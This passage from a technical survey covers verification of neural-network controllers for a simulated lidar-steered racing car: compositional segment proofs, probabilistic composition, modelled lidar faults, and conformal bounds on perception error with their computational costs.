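Six years later, the racing car was still not among the problems. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the same twelve problems, none of which involves a lidar. The networks in the set have at most 12 inputs, while the smallest racing network has 21.

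The closest match is a navigation task in which a simulated robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The robot moves much like a simplified car, and its networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, like the smaller racing controllers. However, the robot's networks receive its position, heading and speed instead of lidar readings.

The task comes with two networks, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other by a method that uses whole sets of states to make the controller more robust. In 2026, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary network and 25 for the robust one. This is just one pair of networks, but the results support the 2020 study's conclusion that training strongly affects how easy a controller is to verify.

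Sasaki and colleagues stress that the competition does not rank the tools. The twelve problems contain 23 cases, because some have several controllers or starting conditions. A tool settles a case with either a proof or a counterexample. In 2026, CROWN-Reach settled 21 cases. CORA settled 20, and one more for a smaller starting set. JuliaReach settled 15. The fourth tool, immrax, reported six results, but for altered problems in which the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

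NNV settled 15 cases in 2025 and did not take part in 2026. In the 2021 comparison, it had returned "unknown" for the sigmoid network on Tora. In 2025, its developers proved a property with the same starting set and goal for that network by splitting the starting set into 384 pieces.

CROWN-Reach is the current tool closest to Verisig in design. It also uses Flow* for the machine's motion and combines the resulting Taylor models with linear bounds on the network's output. A graphics processor can compute these bounds quickly even for very large networks. On the racing car, this would speed up an already small part of the computation, and CROWN-Reach would still need a way to follow the branches at the corners.

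The leading tools still handle switching awkwardly. One of the twelve problems is an aircraft collision avoidance system that switches among nine networks. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for this switching, so their developers wrote special code. CROWN-Reach checked at each step that only one advisory was possible, so it did not have to branch. This is not always possible for a lidar-steered car, because a slice can branch at the corners.

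Verisig, the only tool the organiser had expected to handle the lidar, took part in earlier rounds but not in 2025 or 2026. Sasaki and colleagues now ask for harder problems, with larger networks, more complex dynamics or more demanding properties.

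## Proofs for tracks built from five kinds of segment

Verisig's 2020 proofs cover seven seconds of driving and one right turn. A lap of a track takes longer and has several corners, and the error in the computed sets grows with every control step. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the track into segments and proving each kind of segment safe separately, in a way that lets the proofs be combined in any order. Their guarantee covers every track built from five kinds of segment: a straight, 90-degree right and left turns, and 120-degree right and left turns.

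The modelled car, the hallway width and the networks' 21 lidar rays are the same as in the 2020 study, but the safety rule is looser. The 2020 proofs kept the car's reference point at least 30 cm from the walls. Here the car counts as a square that extends 15 cm from its centre in each direction, and the square must not touch a wall. A standard F1/10 car measures about 33 cm between its axles, so it does not fit inside this 30 cm square, and the new rule would allow some runs in which the nose or tail of a physical car hits a wall.

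### Joining the proofs

The method borrows from Hoare logic, which C. A. R. Hoare introduced in 1969 for proving programs correct. Each piece of a program has a precondition, which must hold before the piece runs, and a postcondition, which then holds when it finishes. If each postcondition implies the next piece's precondition, the whole program is correct.

Here the pieces are track segments. The precondition is that the car's position, heading and speed lie in an entry region at the start of the segment, and the postcondition is that they lie in an exit region at its end. The argument needs three facts:

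- the car starts in the entry region of the first segment;
- from every state in a segment's entry region, the controller drives the car to that segment's exit region without touching a wall;
- every exit region lies inside every entry region, once both are measured from the start of the new segment.

Safety over any number of segments follows by induction. The car starts segment 1 in the entry region. If it starts segment n in the entry region, it crosses that segment safely and finishes in the exit region, which lies inside the entry region of the next segment. The car therefore starts every segment in the entry region and crosses them all safely.

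The same five segment proofs cover tracks with any number of segments in any order. For example, they cover all of the nearly ten million sequences of ten segments, although some of those tracks would overlap themselves on a real floor.

The argument also shows that the car finishes each segment. A car that circled forever in the first hallway would be safe but would never reach the exit region. Verisig can only check that something bad never happens, so Ivanov and colleagues set a time limit for each segment and counted a late arrival as bad.

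Each segment's proof starts afresh from the entry region, so errors in the computed sets no longer build up over the lap. However, the car has to leave every turn on nearly the same line and with nearly the same heading, or the exit region will not fit inside the entry region.

### Training segment by segment

The researchers trained only two steering networks, one for 90-degree right turns and one for 120-degree right turns. For a left turn, the program mirrors the lidar scan, feeds it to a right-turn network and reverses the steering angle. On straights, the car uses the 90-degree network, which keeps it close to the middle. The researchers trained each network in about 15 minutes with TD3, the algorithm also used for the better controllers of 2020.

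The reward changed as the car went through a turn. Before the turn, the car lost points for straying from the middle of the hallway. During the turn, it lost points for the difference between its heading and the direction of the next hallway. Afterwards, it gained points for progress and again lost points for straying from the middle. The researchers wanted the car to finish each turn in a state from which it could start any other segment. This worked less well for the 120-degree turns, where it seemed hard to train a controller to stay in the middle. They went through the whole procedure three or four times with different rewards before they had a controller they could verify.

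For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues also trained single networks, with 64, 128 or 256 neurons per layer, to drive one whole track from lidar readings. None completed a lap safely. Networks that received the car's true state instead of a lidar scan failed too. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network or another reward might have succeeded, and later work supports this. By 2025, a single controller trained in simulation was lapping a physical track faster than an expert human driver. The failures show that dividing the task made training easier with the methods of 2021, but they don't show that a single network cannot learn a track.

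Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) write in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* that making rewards by hand relies heavily on human time and expertise. They replaced this approach with a game between the driver and an adversary that picks the next segment each time the car finishes one. During training, the value of finishing a segment in a given state is the value of driving the worst possible next segment from that state. A car that finishes close to a wall and facing it gets a low value, because at least one possible next segment is then hard to complete. The networks therefore learn to finish facing straight ahead without a reward written for that purpose. On simulated F1/10 tracks with the same five kinds of segment, the method did better than existing training methods. They did not verify the resulting controllers, which would be far harder to verify than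 the networks of 2021 because they take all 1081 lidar rays and also control the throttle.

### Guessing the segment from lidar

The car isn't given its current segment, so a mode predictor estimates it from the lidar scan. The predictor consists of six neural networks, each with two layers of 32 neurons. Five are exit detectors, one for each kind of segment, which predict whether the car has left a segment of that kind. The sixth predicts which kind of segment the car is in.

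At each scan, the program runs the exit detector for the currently guessed segment. If the detector outputs "not exited", the program keeps the guess. Otherwise, the sixth network makes a new guess, and the program uses the matching steering network. The program can recover from a wrong guess because that segment's exit detector should reject it at the next scan.

Some wrong guesses are unavoidable. In both kinds of turn, the corner is about 5 m from the start of the segment, which is also the range of the lidar. A car that has just entered a turn therefore receives the same scan as a car in a long straight, and no network could tell the two apart. For the same reason, a car near the end of one segment cannot yet detect what kind of segment comes next. Its scans, and therefore its steering, are the same whatever follows, so each segment can have its own proof.

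The proof allows for wrong guesses by the mode predictor. The model of a 120-degree turn fixes the shape of the walls, but the predictor's output decides which network steers. If the computed set of scans allows more than one guess, the verifier follows each as a separate branch, and the proof succeeds only if the car reaches the exit region in every branch. A successful proof therefore shows that wrong guesses are harmless for a car that starts in the entry region. In simulated runs, the predictor was sometimes wrong far from a turn, but it switched to the correct guess in time.

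The mode predictor makes verification harder in two ways. Its networks are part of the loop, so the verifier has to compute their possible outputs as well as the steering angle. What the program does with a scan also depends on its previous prediction, so the verifier has to track that prediction in every branch.

### Finding the entry region

An entry region that is too large contains states from which the car crashes or finishes off line. If the region is too small, the car may finish just outside it. A suitable region is hard to find by hand, so the researchers wrote a program that searches for one using simulated runs.

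The program represents each region as a box, with a lower and upper limit for each quantity. It starts simulated cars at random points in the current boxes and collects two kinds of example. An unsafe example is a starting state that led to a crash, and the entry box must exclude it. An implication example is a pair of states in which the first led to the second. If the first state is inside the box for its region, the second must be inside the box for its own region.

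As an invented example, suppose the entry box spans 76 to 80 cm from the left wall, and a car starting at 80 cm leaves the turn at 82 cm. The exit box must then grow to include 82 cm, and so must the entry box, because every exit state is also an entry state for the next segment. The program then tries new runs from the added strip. If the controller steers cars back towards one line, the growth soon stops. Otherwise, the box grows until it includes an unsafe example, and the search fails.

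Ivanov and colleagues proved that, for a given collection of examples, the search ends and finds the smallest boxes that fit, if any exist. The next simulated run might still contradict these boxes, so they are only candidates until Verisig proves them correct.

The search arrived at one entry region for all five segments:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance from the left wall | 0.75 to 0.83 m |
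| Distance past the start of the segment | 0 to 0.24 m |
| Heading relative to the hallway | 0.0042 radians to the right to 0.002 radians to the left |
| Speed | exactly 2.4 m/s |

The strip extends from the centre line to 8 cm right of it. The headings span 0.36 degrees. The 0.24 m along the hallway is the distance the car can travel into the new segment before its first scan there.

The exit region of the 90-degree right turn shows how the regions fit together. The car finishes between 5.67 and 5.75 m from the start of that segment, measured along the original direction. The new hallway spans 5 to 6.5 m in that direction, with its left wall at 6.5 m. The car is therefore 0.75 to 0.83 m from that wall, the same range allowed at the entry.

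A proof for the right turn does not cover the left turn, because the strip lies to one side of the centre line and the mirrored turn would start and end in a strip to the left of it. The mode predictor may also treat left and right differently, so the researchers verified all four turns separately.

### Straights of any length

A straight can have any length above a minimum, so no single computation from entry to exit covers every case. The proof for straights therefore uses a second induction, within the segment. This works because a scan in a long straight hallway does not depend on how far along the car is, so only the sideways position, heading and speed matter.

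The obvious approach, finding a range of positions and headings that the car never leaves, is hard because a car at the edge of the range can briefly leave it. If the range ends 85 cm from the left wall and the car is there, pointing slightly to the right, it immediately leaves the range, even though the controller soon steers it back.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore looked for a smaller set to which the car keeps returning, called a recurrent set. The proof has two parts:

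- From anywhere in the entry region, the car reaches the recurrent set before the shortest allowed straight ends.
- From anywhere in the recurrent set, the car returns to it after a fixed number of steps and further down the hallway. On the way, its sideways position, heading and speed stay within the limits of the exit region.

After the first part, the car goes through one cycle after another, each ending where the next can begin. Wherever the straight ends, the car is either in the recurrent set or between two visits to it, and in both cases it meets the exit region's limits. Verisig handled the second part in a single computation, which took 0.04 hours (about two and a half minutes) and covers the rest of every straight.

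### What the proofs cost

The turns took far longer to verify. To allow for approximation errors, the researchers made the regions slightly larger than those found in the search. They then cut the entry region into 5 mm by 5 mm squares, 20 across the hallway and 50 along it, and verified each of the 1,000 squares separately. The table gives averages per computation, and the total time is the number of computations multiplied by the average time.

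| Segment | Computations | Branches | Hours each | Total core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right | 1,000 | 8.22 | 5.80 | 5,800 |
| 90-degree left | 1,000 | 6.77 | 7.08 | 7,080 |
| 120-degree right | 1,000 | 12.17 | 12.22 | 12,220 |
| 120-degree left | 1,000 | 14.62 | 11.41 | 11,410 |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 1.35 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Straight, second part | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Verifying the four turns took about 36,500 core-hours, roughly 18 times as much as the ten complete proofs of 2020 combined. That is at least 19 days on the researchers' 80-core machine. However, the computation only has to be done once, and it does not increase with the length of the track.

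The 120-degree turns were the hardest to verify. They have more open space, so more rays can reach different walls, and the sharper steering magnifies small errors. Some squares produced more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. Analyzing the networks took only about 5% of the time.

Most of the computing time is needed because the car may travel up to 24 cm before its first scan in a new segment. Ivanov and colleagues also verified the turns assuming that the car scanned exactly as it crossed the boundary. That took 20 slices per turn, at 2 to 3 hours each, or about 210 core-hours for all four turns. Allowing for the delay took about 175 times as many core-hours, because there were 50 times as many computations and each took longer. Uncertainty in a physical car's heading and readings would add more dimensions to divide.

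Verification took far less computation for a version of the car without lidar. In that version, the networks receive the car's heading and its distances to the corners, and the current segment is available to the program. Verisig needed 24 computations of less than five minutes for each right turn, or 3.6 core-hours for the two turns, compared with about 18,000 core-hours with lidar. The entry region was also nearly four times as wide, at 30 cm. The lidar model is probably the main reason for the difference, but it does not explain all of it, because the version without lidar also has smaller networks and no mode predictor.

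### A narrow target in an ideal hallway

Ivanov and colleagues did all of this in simulation, not on a physical car. Their simulated lidar is free of faults and has no missing rays, as in their 2020 model.

A fault could do more damage to the new guarantee than to a proof for a single turn, because the induction requires the car to start every segment inside the entry region. If the car once starts a segment outside it, the proof no longer covers that segment or any later one. The car can also easily miss the region, since one wrong command at full steering can turn it by 8 degrees before the next scan, more than twenty times the entire range of allowed headings. A missing ray just before a boundary could therefore put the car outside the region. The car might well recover, since the controller steers back towards the middle, but the proof would not guarantee this.

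Even without faults, nobody could place a physical car in the entry region by hand, because its heading must be accurate to a quarter of a degree and it must already be moving at 2.4 m/s. To use the proof for a car starting from rest, engineers would also have to prove that the car reaches the entry region from wherever they put it down. The guarantee also depends on the exact shapes of the segments, so it doesn't cover a 100-degree corner, a wider hallway or a junction.

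### A probability of failure instead of a proof

If a segment proof of this kind fails, engineers learn little about how dangerous the controller is. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) keeps the division into segments but computes the probability that the car fails. In this system, the network estimates where the car is from 21 lidar readings, and an ordinary program, not the network, uses the estimate to choose the steering.

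Watson and colleagues simplified the car's motion to moves on a grid, one cell per step, with the car facing one of eight directions 45 degrees apart. Before each move, the car can turn 45 degrees left or right or keep its heading. There are three kinds of segment (straight, left turn and right turn). The car fails if it hits the edge of the track or takes more than 30 steps to finish a segment. They also assume that the mode predictor always identifies the car's segment correctly. With perfect position estimates, a car that enters a segment facing forward never fails, so every failure in their results starts with a wrong estimate by the network.

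The method treats the network as a black box. For each grid state in each kind of segment, the researchers simulated 1,000 scans from slightly different positions and counted how often the network gave each estimate. If, for example, 970 of the scans from a state lead to a right turn and 30 lead straight on, the model gives those moves probabilities of 97% and 3%. The model is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Its size does not depend on the size of the network, and verification requires no equations for the lidar as long as there are enough recorded scans.

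The researchers then summarised each segment in a vector b and a matrix A. For each starting state, b gives the probability of failing in the segment, and A gives the probabilities of finishing it in each possible state. For two segments in a row, the failure probabilities are

b₁ + A₁b₂

since the car either fails in the first segment or gets through it and fails in the second. Longer tracks need only more multiplications. Computing the summaries for all three segments took about six minutes on a laptop.

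The table shows the worst-case probability of failure for five short tracks under three starting conditions. Each condition must hold with at least 90% probability, and the car always starts within two cells of the centre and within 45 degrees of straight ahead.

| Track | Centred and facing forward | Within one cell of the centre | Two cells to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four left turns | 33.8% | 58.6% | 80.4% |
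| Four right turns | 6.9% | 11.8% | 21.3% |
| Four straights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% | 52.2% | 51.3% |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% | 11.0% | 20.3% |

The controller is weakest on left turns. For a car that starts centred, a track with one left turn after a right turn is more dangerous than a track with four left turns. This is probably because the right turn leaves the car to the right of the centre, where left turns often go wrong. The risk on the track with the right turn hardly depends on where the car started, which fits this explanation. Testing each segment only from the centre line would have missed the problem.

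For tracks whose layout nobody knows in advance, Watson and colleagues use an induction like the one from 2021. In place of an entry region they have a condition on the probabilities of the car's possible states. If every kind of segment preserves this condition among the cars that get through, and fails with a probability of at most ε whenever the condition holds at the start, then the probability of failure over k segments is at most

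1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The smallest ε that Watson and colleagues found for tracks with all three kinds of segment was 0.74. This is useless as a safety guarantee, since the bound is already 93% after two segments. Without left turns, ε falls to 0.13, which gives a bound of 43% after four segments and 75% after ten. For straights alone, ε is zero, so the bound is zero for any number of segments. The bounds are pessimistic because they assume the worst permitted starting condition for every segment. The researchers add that even the exact figures should be "taken with a grain of salt", because the grid is so different from a real car.

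The numbers are not comparable with the 2021 result because the two guarantees are of different kinds. The 2021 proof rules out failure from every state in a continuous entry region, but only for networks and sensors that Verisig can handle. The 2025 method can handle any network, but its result is a probability in a coarse model whose own probabilities are estimates. If the network never made a particular mistake in 1,000 scans, the model gives that mistake a probability of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The zero for straights therefore reflects the recorded counts and does not prove that the network never errs there. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces each transition probability in such a model with a confidence interval, so that the final result accounts for the limited data.

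The Markov chain also draws a new estimate at every step, as if the network's mistakes were independent. But a shiny panel can spoil several scans in a row, and a run of similar mistakes is more dangerous than the same number spread over a lap.

The method would nevertheless suit a hallway with reflective surfaces better than the 2021 proof does, because engineers could build the model from scans recorded there. Watson and colleagues used only simulated scans for the F1Tenth car. But they also studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to keep an aeroplane on the centre line of a taxiway, and built separate models for bright and dark images. The network judged the plane's heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. For a plane that very probably starts on the centre line and pointing along it, the worst-case probability of straying too far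 was 3% over two bright stretches and 55% over two dark ones. Engineers could likewise build separate models for a covered and an uncovered hallway.

The boundaries between segments remain difficult to handle even without a grid. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,000 runs of a neural driving controller in each of four road segments in a simulator. To estimate its behaviour on longer routes, they weighted each run by how likely the preceding segment was to end in that run's starting state. For a rule against driving too slowly for too long, the estimates for seven routes came within 5.4 percentage points of direct simulation, but one estimate for a rule about sustained steering was off by 11.6 points. Pomalapally and colleagues trace this error to a boundary where the recorded runs had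 not started from the states in which cars actually arrived.

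## Adding lidar faults to the verified model

The earlier Verisig proofs assume that the lidar correctly measures every wall within range, but on the physical car it did not. In 2020, Ivanov and colleagues tried and failed to train a controller that could cope with missing rays. In December 2023, Waite, Ivanov and colleagues presented a proof for the same car in a model where rays go missing. They kept one of the 2020 controllers unchanged and put a second network in front of it to repair the scans.

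### Finding the faults in the 2020 recordings

Waite and colleagues took their faults from real scans in 115 recorded runs, about ten for each of the twelve controllers from 2020. The recordings evidently come from the uncovered hallway, because the safe-run rates they list match the rates there for every controller except the one whose score is in doubt.

The recorded scans do not mark the faults. A reading of 5 m may be a missing ray or a correct measurement down the next hallway. To tell the two apart, the researchers needed the car's position, which the recordings do not include. They estimated it with a particle filter, a program that tracks many guesses of the car's position and heading. It moves each guess according to the car's equations, calculates what the lidar should read from there, and keeps the guesses that best match the recorded scan.

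For each estimated position, they then computed the canonical scan, which is what a faultless lidar would record from that position. It comes from the 2020 observation model. They compared it with the recorded scan ray by ray and labelled a ray faulty if the two readings differed by more than a threshold t:

fault label = 1 if |canonical reading − recorded reading| > t, otherwise 0

The researchers chose the threshold that made their reconstructed scans match the real ones most closely.

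The labels can only be as accurate as the estimated positions. When a ray meets a wall at a shallow angle, a small error in the estimated heading could make a good reading look like a fault. The particle filter also had to estimate the position from scans with missing rays.

### A network that predicts missing rays

Waite and colleagues divide sensor noise into two types. Benign noise changes slowly as the car moves, like dim light that affects a whole camera image. Adversarial noise is large and can appear or vanish when the car moves slightly, like a missing ray. The term "adversarial" is also used for inputs that fool image classifiers, but no adversary chooses the missing rays in this model.

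Their formal definition of benign noise is too loose to exclude missing rays. It requires only that, for any given distance between two positions, there is a limit on how much the noise at them can differ. Any sensor with a limited range meets this condition, even a lidar with missing rays, because its errors cannot differ by more than a fixed amount. The informal description is therefore a better guide to what they did.

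The distinction matters because a network's output changes continuously with its input. A network trained to produce faulty scans directly could not jump from a reading of 1 m to one of 5 m. It would also produce readings of 2 or 3 m in between, and the verifier would have to consider them even though they may never occur in the hallway.

The researchers therefore trained a classifier, a network that sorts its inputs into categories. It takes the car's position and heading and the 21 canonical readings, and predicts for each ray whether it is faulty. The modelled reading is then

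- the canonical reading, if the classifier's answer for that ray is 0;
- 5 m, the lidar's maximum range, if the answer is 1.

Faulty rays are less common than good ones, so a classifier could get most rays right by never predicting a fault. To prevent this, the researchers weighted faulty rays four times as heavily as good ones in training.

They trained classifiers of five sizes, partly to find the largest that Verisig could handle. The smallest, with three layers of 100 neurons, got all 21 rays right in 61% of scans. The largest, with six layers of 200, got them all right in every scan. For the proof they used a network with five layers of 100 neurons, which got all the rays right in 87% of scans. It has about 45,000 weights and biases, eight times as many as the controller.

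### How well the modelled faults match the real ones

Waite and colleagues measured these percentages on the training scans because they had too little data to keep a separate test set. At ten scans a second, the 115 seven-second runs contain about 8,000 scans, while the largest classifier has over 200,000 weights and biases, so its perfect score may only mean that it memorised the recordings.

They checked the noise model in two other ways. First, they gave the controllers both real and modelled scans and compared the steering angles. The average difference was small, but the largest was sometimes 30 degrees, the difference between full left and full right. Second, they simulated all twelve controllers with the modelled faults and compared the crash rates with those of the physical car. They regard this as a partial substitute for a test set, because the simulated cars strayed somewhat from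 the recorded paths.

Waite and colleagues describe the number of crashes as very close to the real number. For most controllers it is, but for one it is far off. Four of the controllers also appear in the cruder simulation of 2020, in which Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays at random around the turn:

| Controller | Safe on the car, uncovered hallway | Safe with modelled faults | Safe with five random rays missing |
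|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, network 1 | 0% | 16% | 24% |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, network 2 | 40% | 88% | 51% |
| TD3, 64 neurons, network 1 | 90% | 64% | 75% |
| TD3, 128 neurons, network 1 | 90% | 95% | 83% |

The learned model came closer to the physical result for two controllers, and the random faults came closer for the other two. Bad luck on the physical car cannot plausibly explain the gap in the second row, because a controller with a true safe rate of 88% would have less than one chance in a thousand of only four safe runs in ten. All five classifiers gave this controller a rate of 84% to 89%, so a larger network did not help. The model is missing something that made the controller crash in the real hallway.

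### The denoiser

The network in front of the controller, called a denoiser, has a single layer of 100 neurons. It estimates the canonical scan from the 21 readings of a faulty scan and passes the estimate to the controller. Waite and colleagues trained it on pairs of recorded and canonical scans from the same 115 runs.

The task is feasible because a scan contains far more information than is needed to locate the car. In a hallway of known shape, the car's position and heading, which are three numbers, determine all 21 readings. Suppose the wall on the left is 0.75 m away and the ray to the right reads 5 m. Either that ray is missing or the car has reached the opening of the next hallway. If the ray straight ahead reads 4 m, the car has not reached the opening yet, so the right ray is missing and the wall on that side must be 0.75 m away. The denoiser can learn to use these relationships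 between rays without being given explicit rules.

Repairing the scan avoids retraining the controller. For a different hallway of the same shape, engineers could in principle keep the controller and the canonical model and replace only the noise model and the denoiser.

### The proof and its cost

In the verified model, the lidar equations produce a canonical scan. The classifier removes some of its rays, the denoiser repairs the scan, and the controller turns the result into a steering angle. On a physical car, the real lidar would replace the equations and the classifier.

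The researchers chose the second TD3 network with 64 neurons per layer. It was already one of the best, with nine safe runs out of ten in the uncovered hallway. With the modelled faults but no denoiser, the car drove safely in 92% of simulated runs. When they added the denoiser, Verisig proved that the car could not crash in the model from any point in the 20 cm starting strip used in 2020.

To ensure progress, the proof also requires that after seven seconds the car be at least 2.5 m from the left wall of the first hallway, which puts it at least 1 m past the inner corner. Waite and colleagues chose this point because the real recordings end at about that distance and the noise model is unreliable beyond it.

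The researchers began by dividing the whole strip into 8,000 slices, each 0.025 mm wide, and split any slice that took longer than 24 hours to verify. The narrowest slices were 0.001 mm wide. The table compares this proof with the 2020 proof for the same controller. Its totals assume that the published averages are per slice.

| | Without faults, 2020 | With faults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in the loop | 1 | 3 |
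| Slice width | 5 mm | 0.025 mm or less |
| Number of slices | 40 | 8,236 |
| Average time per slice | 8,094 s | 10,733 s |
| Part of that time spent on networks | 853 s | 4,482 s |
| Average branches per slice | 2.75 | 6.88 |
| Total core-hours | 90 | about 24,600 |

The proof with faults took about 270 times as many core-hours as the proof without them, enough to occupy a 95-core server for eleven days. The time per slice rose by only a third, so nearly all the increase came from the larger number of slices.

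Missing rays require narrow slices because the classifier can label a ray missing on one side of a slice and present on the other. The verifier then has to follow both cases, one with a reading of perhaps 1 m and the other with 5 m. In a very narrow slice, all the cars are in nearly the same place, so the classifier gives them the same answer for most rays. Even with narrow slices, the average number of branches more than doubled.

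Smooth noise caused much less branching. In the same paper, Waite and colleagues verified a version of Mountain Car in which the controller receives blurred or low-contrast images. Those proofs averaged between 1.02 and 1.38 branches but still took 13 to 17 hours per slice, because the images made the networks larger.

The factor of 270 is only a rough measure of how much harder the faults made verification. In 2020, Ivanov and colleagues started with wide slices and narrowed them only when a proof failed, whereas the 2023 proof started with very narrow ones. Some of those narrow slices might have succeeded at a greater width, in which case the factor is too high. Verisig had also become much faster between the two proofs, and if the 2023 proof benefited from this, the factor is too low. The computers and the exact property also differed.

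### What the proof assumes about faults

The noise model allows any number of the 21 rays to be missing. A missing ray always reads 5 m and every other ray is exactly right, so the model cannot exactly represent a ray that bounces off a metal panel and reads 3 m.

The strongest assumption is that the classifier always removes the same rays for any given position and heading. The proof covers every starting position in the strip, but only one pattern of faults for each position and heading the car can reach. It does not show that the car is safe if an additional or different ray goes missing.

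This assumption already fails in the recordings. The classifier got at least one ray wrong in 13% of the scans it was trained on. The modelled car needs about 45 scans to get 1 m past the corner, so a typical run would include about six scans that differ from the model. Many of these differences may be harmless, especially after the denoiser has repaired the scan, but the proof does not show that they are.

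A stronger proof would allow any rays to go missing, up to a maximum number. With five of 21 rays missing, a single scan has 20,349 possible patterns, and the pattern could change at every scan, so following each possibility separately would be infeasible. The verifier could instead give each ray an interval from its correct reading up to 5 m, but the resulting range of steering angles would probably be too wide for a proof. Fixing the pattern makes the computation possible but gives a much weaker guarantee.

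Using the classifier also limits the proof to one hallway, because the classifier takes the car's position as an input and can learn that rays go missing beside a particular metal surface. If someone moves that surface, installs another one or opens a door, the learned pattern no longer applies. The denoiser may fail too, since it was trained on the same recordings. Engineers would have to record new runs, retrain both networks and repeat the proof.

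Waite and colleagues left physical experiments with the denoiser to future work, and they did not use it when comparing their noise model with the recorded runs. Replaying recorded scans could show whether the denoiser repairs them well, but not whether the car would get round the corner, because the car's steering determines which scans come next. It is therefore unknown whether the verified combination of controller and denoiser would have done better in the uncovered hallway than the controller alone, which completed nine out of ten runs safely.

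### Bounding the error instead of modelling the faults

Waite and colleagues suggested including a statistical bound on the remaining error in a future proof. Two later papers by an overlapping group of researchers use a statistical bound, but without modelling the sensor. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method on Mountain Car. Geng and colleagues extended it to the lidar-steered racing car in December 2025.

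The method requires a car whose perception and control are separate. In the December 2025 version, a convolutional network and a particle filter turn 21 lidar readings into an estimate of how far the car is from a reference path and how far its heading is off. The controller adds the two errors and steers 15 degrees one way or the other, depending on the sign of the sum. The proof replaces the lidar, the network and the filter with a single statement:

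estimated error = true error + v, where |v| ≤ η

Here v is the perception error and η is a bound on it. The network's size no longer affects verification, so the researchers could use a convolutional network, which Ivanov and colleagues had avoided in 2020.

The bound comes from conformal prediction, a way to turn past errors into a limit on future ones. Suppose there are N recorded runs, each with a score equal to its largest perception error. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − α, one sorts the N scores and takes the one in position

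⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 951st smallest score. A new run then has at least a 95% chance of staying within the bound throughout. No assumption about the shape of the error distribution is necessary.

A single bound for the whole track would be needlessly loose in most places, because the car's perception is poor near the corner and good elsewhere. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the floor into rectangular regions and compute a separate bound for each. The regions share the permitted 5% chance of failure, so the probability that at least one bound fails is still at most 5%. With nine equal shares, each region's bound must hold with a probability of about 99.4%, which corresponds to the 996th of 1,000 scores. A search program chooses the boundaries and the shares, giving priority to tight bounds where the car spends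 the most time and early in the run, before errors have grown.

The usual alternative is a separate bound for each moment in time, which fits a racing car less well if the runs start in different places. Here they start anywhere in a box 20 cm wide and 1 m long. At 2.4 m/s, a car from the back of the box reaches the corner about four scans after one from the front, so a bound based on time has to cover the corner's large errors for longer.

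Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 five-second runs, using 1,000 to choose the regions, 1,000 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. With nine regions, the perception error stayed within the bounds in 97.5% of the test runs. Letting the bounds depend on position gave slightly better results for this car than time-based bounds. Verisig's computed sets stayed at least 20.95 cm from the walls, compared with 19.99 cm for the best result with time-based bounds. The total area of the sets was about 0.5% smaller than with the best time-based bounds, whereas on Mountain Car their total width was 21% smaller.

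The verified distance is also less than the 30 cm that the 2020 proofs required, and it may be too short for a car pointing towards the wall.

Most of the difficulty came from the controller. Whenever the estimated error could be either positive or negative, the verifier had to follow one branch with full left steering and another with full right. Geng and colleagues limited the number of branches by merging those whose computed sets lay close together. With at most 25 branches per step, verification took 49 hours, but the verified distance fell to 9 cm. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and the distance was 20.95 cm. Allowing 500 tripled the time without improving the distance, because the car passes closest to the wall just after the corner, before the branches have multiplied.

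Unlike the 2023 proof, the 95% guarantee allows for errors that vary from run to run in the same place, but it applies to a randomly chosen run, not to every starting position. Up to one run in twenty may leave the computed sets, though such a run does not necessarily crash. The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the recorded ones, so a newly installed metal panel would invalidate both the guarantee and the learned fault pattern.

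The racing-car study used simulated scans without missing rays, and no physical car. Applying the method to the uncovered hallway would require new recordings with an independent measurement of the car's position, and more runs of a single controller. A finite bound at 95% confidence needs at least 19 runs for one region and 179 for nine equal regions, but the 2020 study recorded only ten runs per controller in that hallway.

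## Statistical guarantees and runtime monitors

Geng and colleagues used statistics only for the perception error and still used Verisig to compute where the car could go. One can also judge a controller from its runs alone, without computing reachable sets. Random noise then causes no difficulty, because each run includes whatever noise occurred. In a worst-case proof, noise on 21 rays over 70 control steps adds 1,470 unknowns, and the verifier must allow for every combination of them, even one in which every ray errs in the most harmful direction at every step.

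### A score for each run

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, applied this approach to the racing car. They give each run a robustness score, which is the car's smallest distance from a wall at any moment minus the distance it was required to keep:

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − d_required)

A positive score means that the car kept its distance throughout, and the size of the score is the margin. The risk measures treat larger values as worse, so the calculations use Z = −ρ.

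The average of Z is a poor guide to safety, because many comfortable runs can hide a few crashes. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore look at the bad tail of the distribution. The value at risk at level β is the smallest number that Z stays at or below with probability at least β:

VaR_β(Z) = min { a : P(Z ≤ a) ≥ β }

The conditional value at risk is, roughly, the average of Z over the worst 1 − β of runs:

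CVaR_β(Z) = min over a of ( a + E[max(Z − a, 0)] / (1 − β) )

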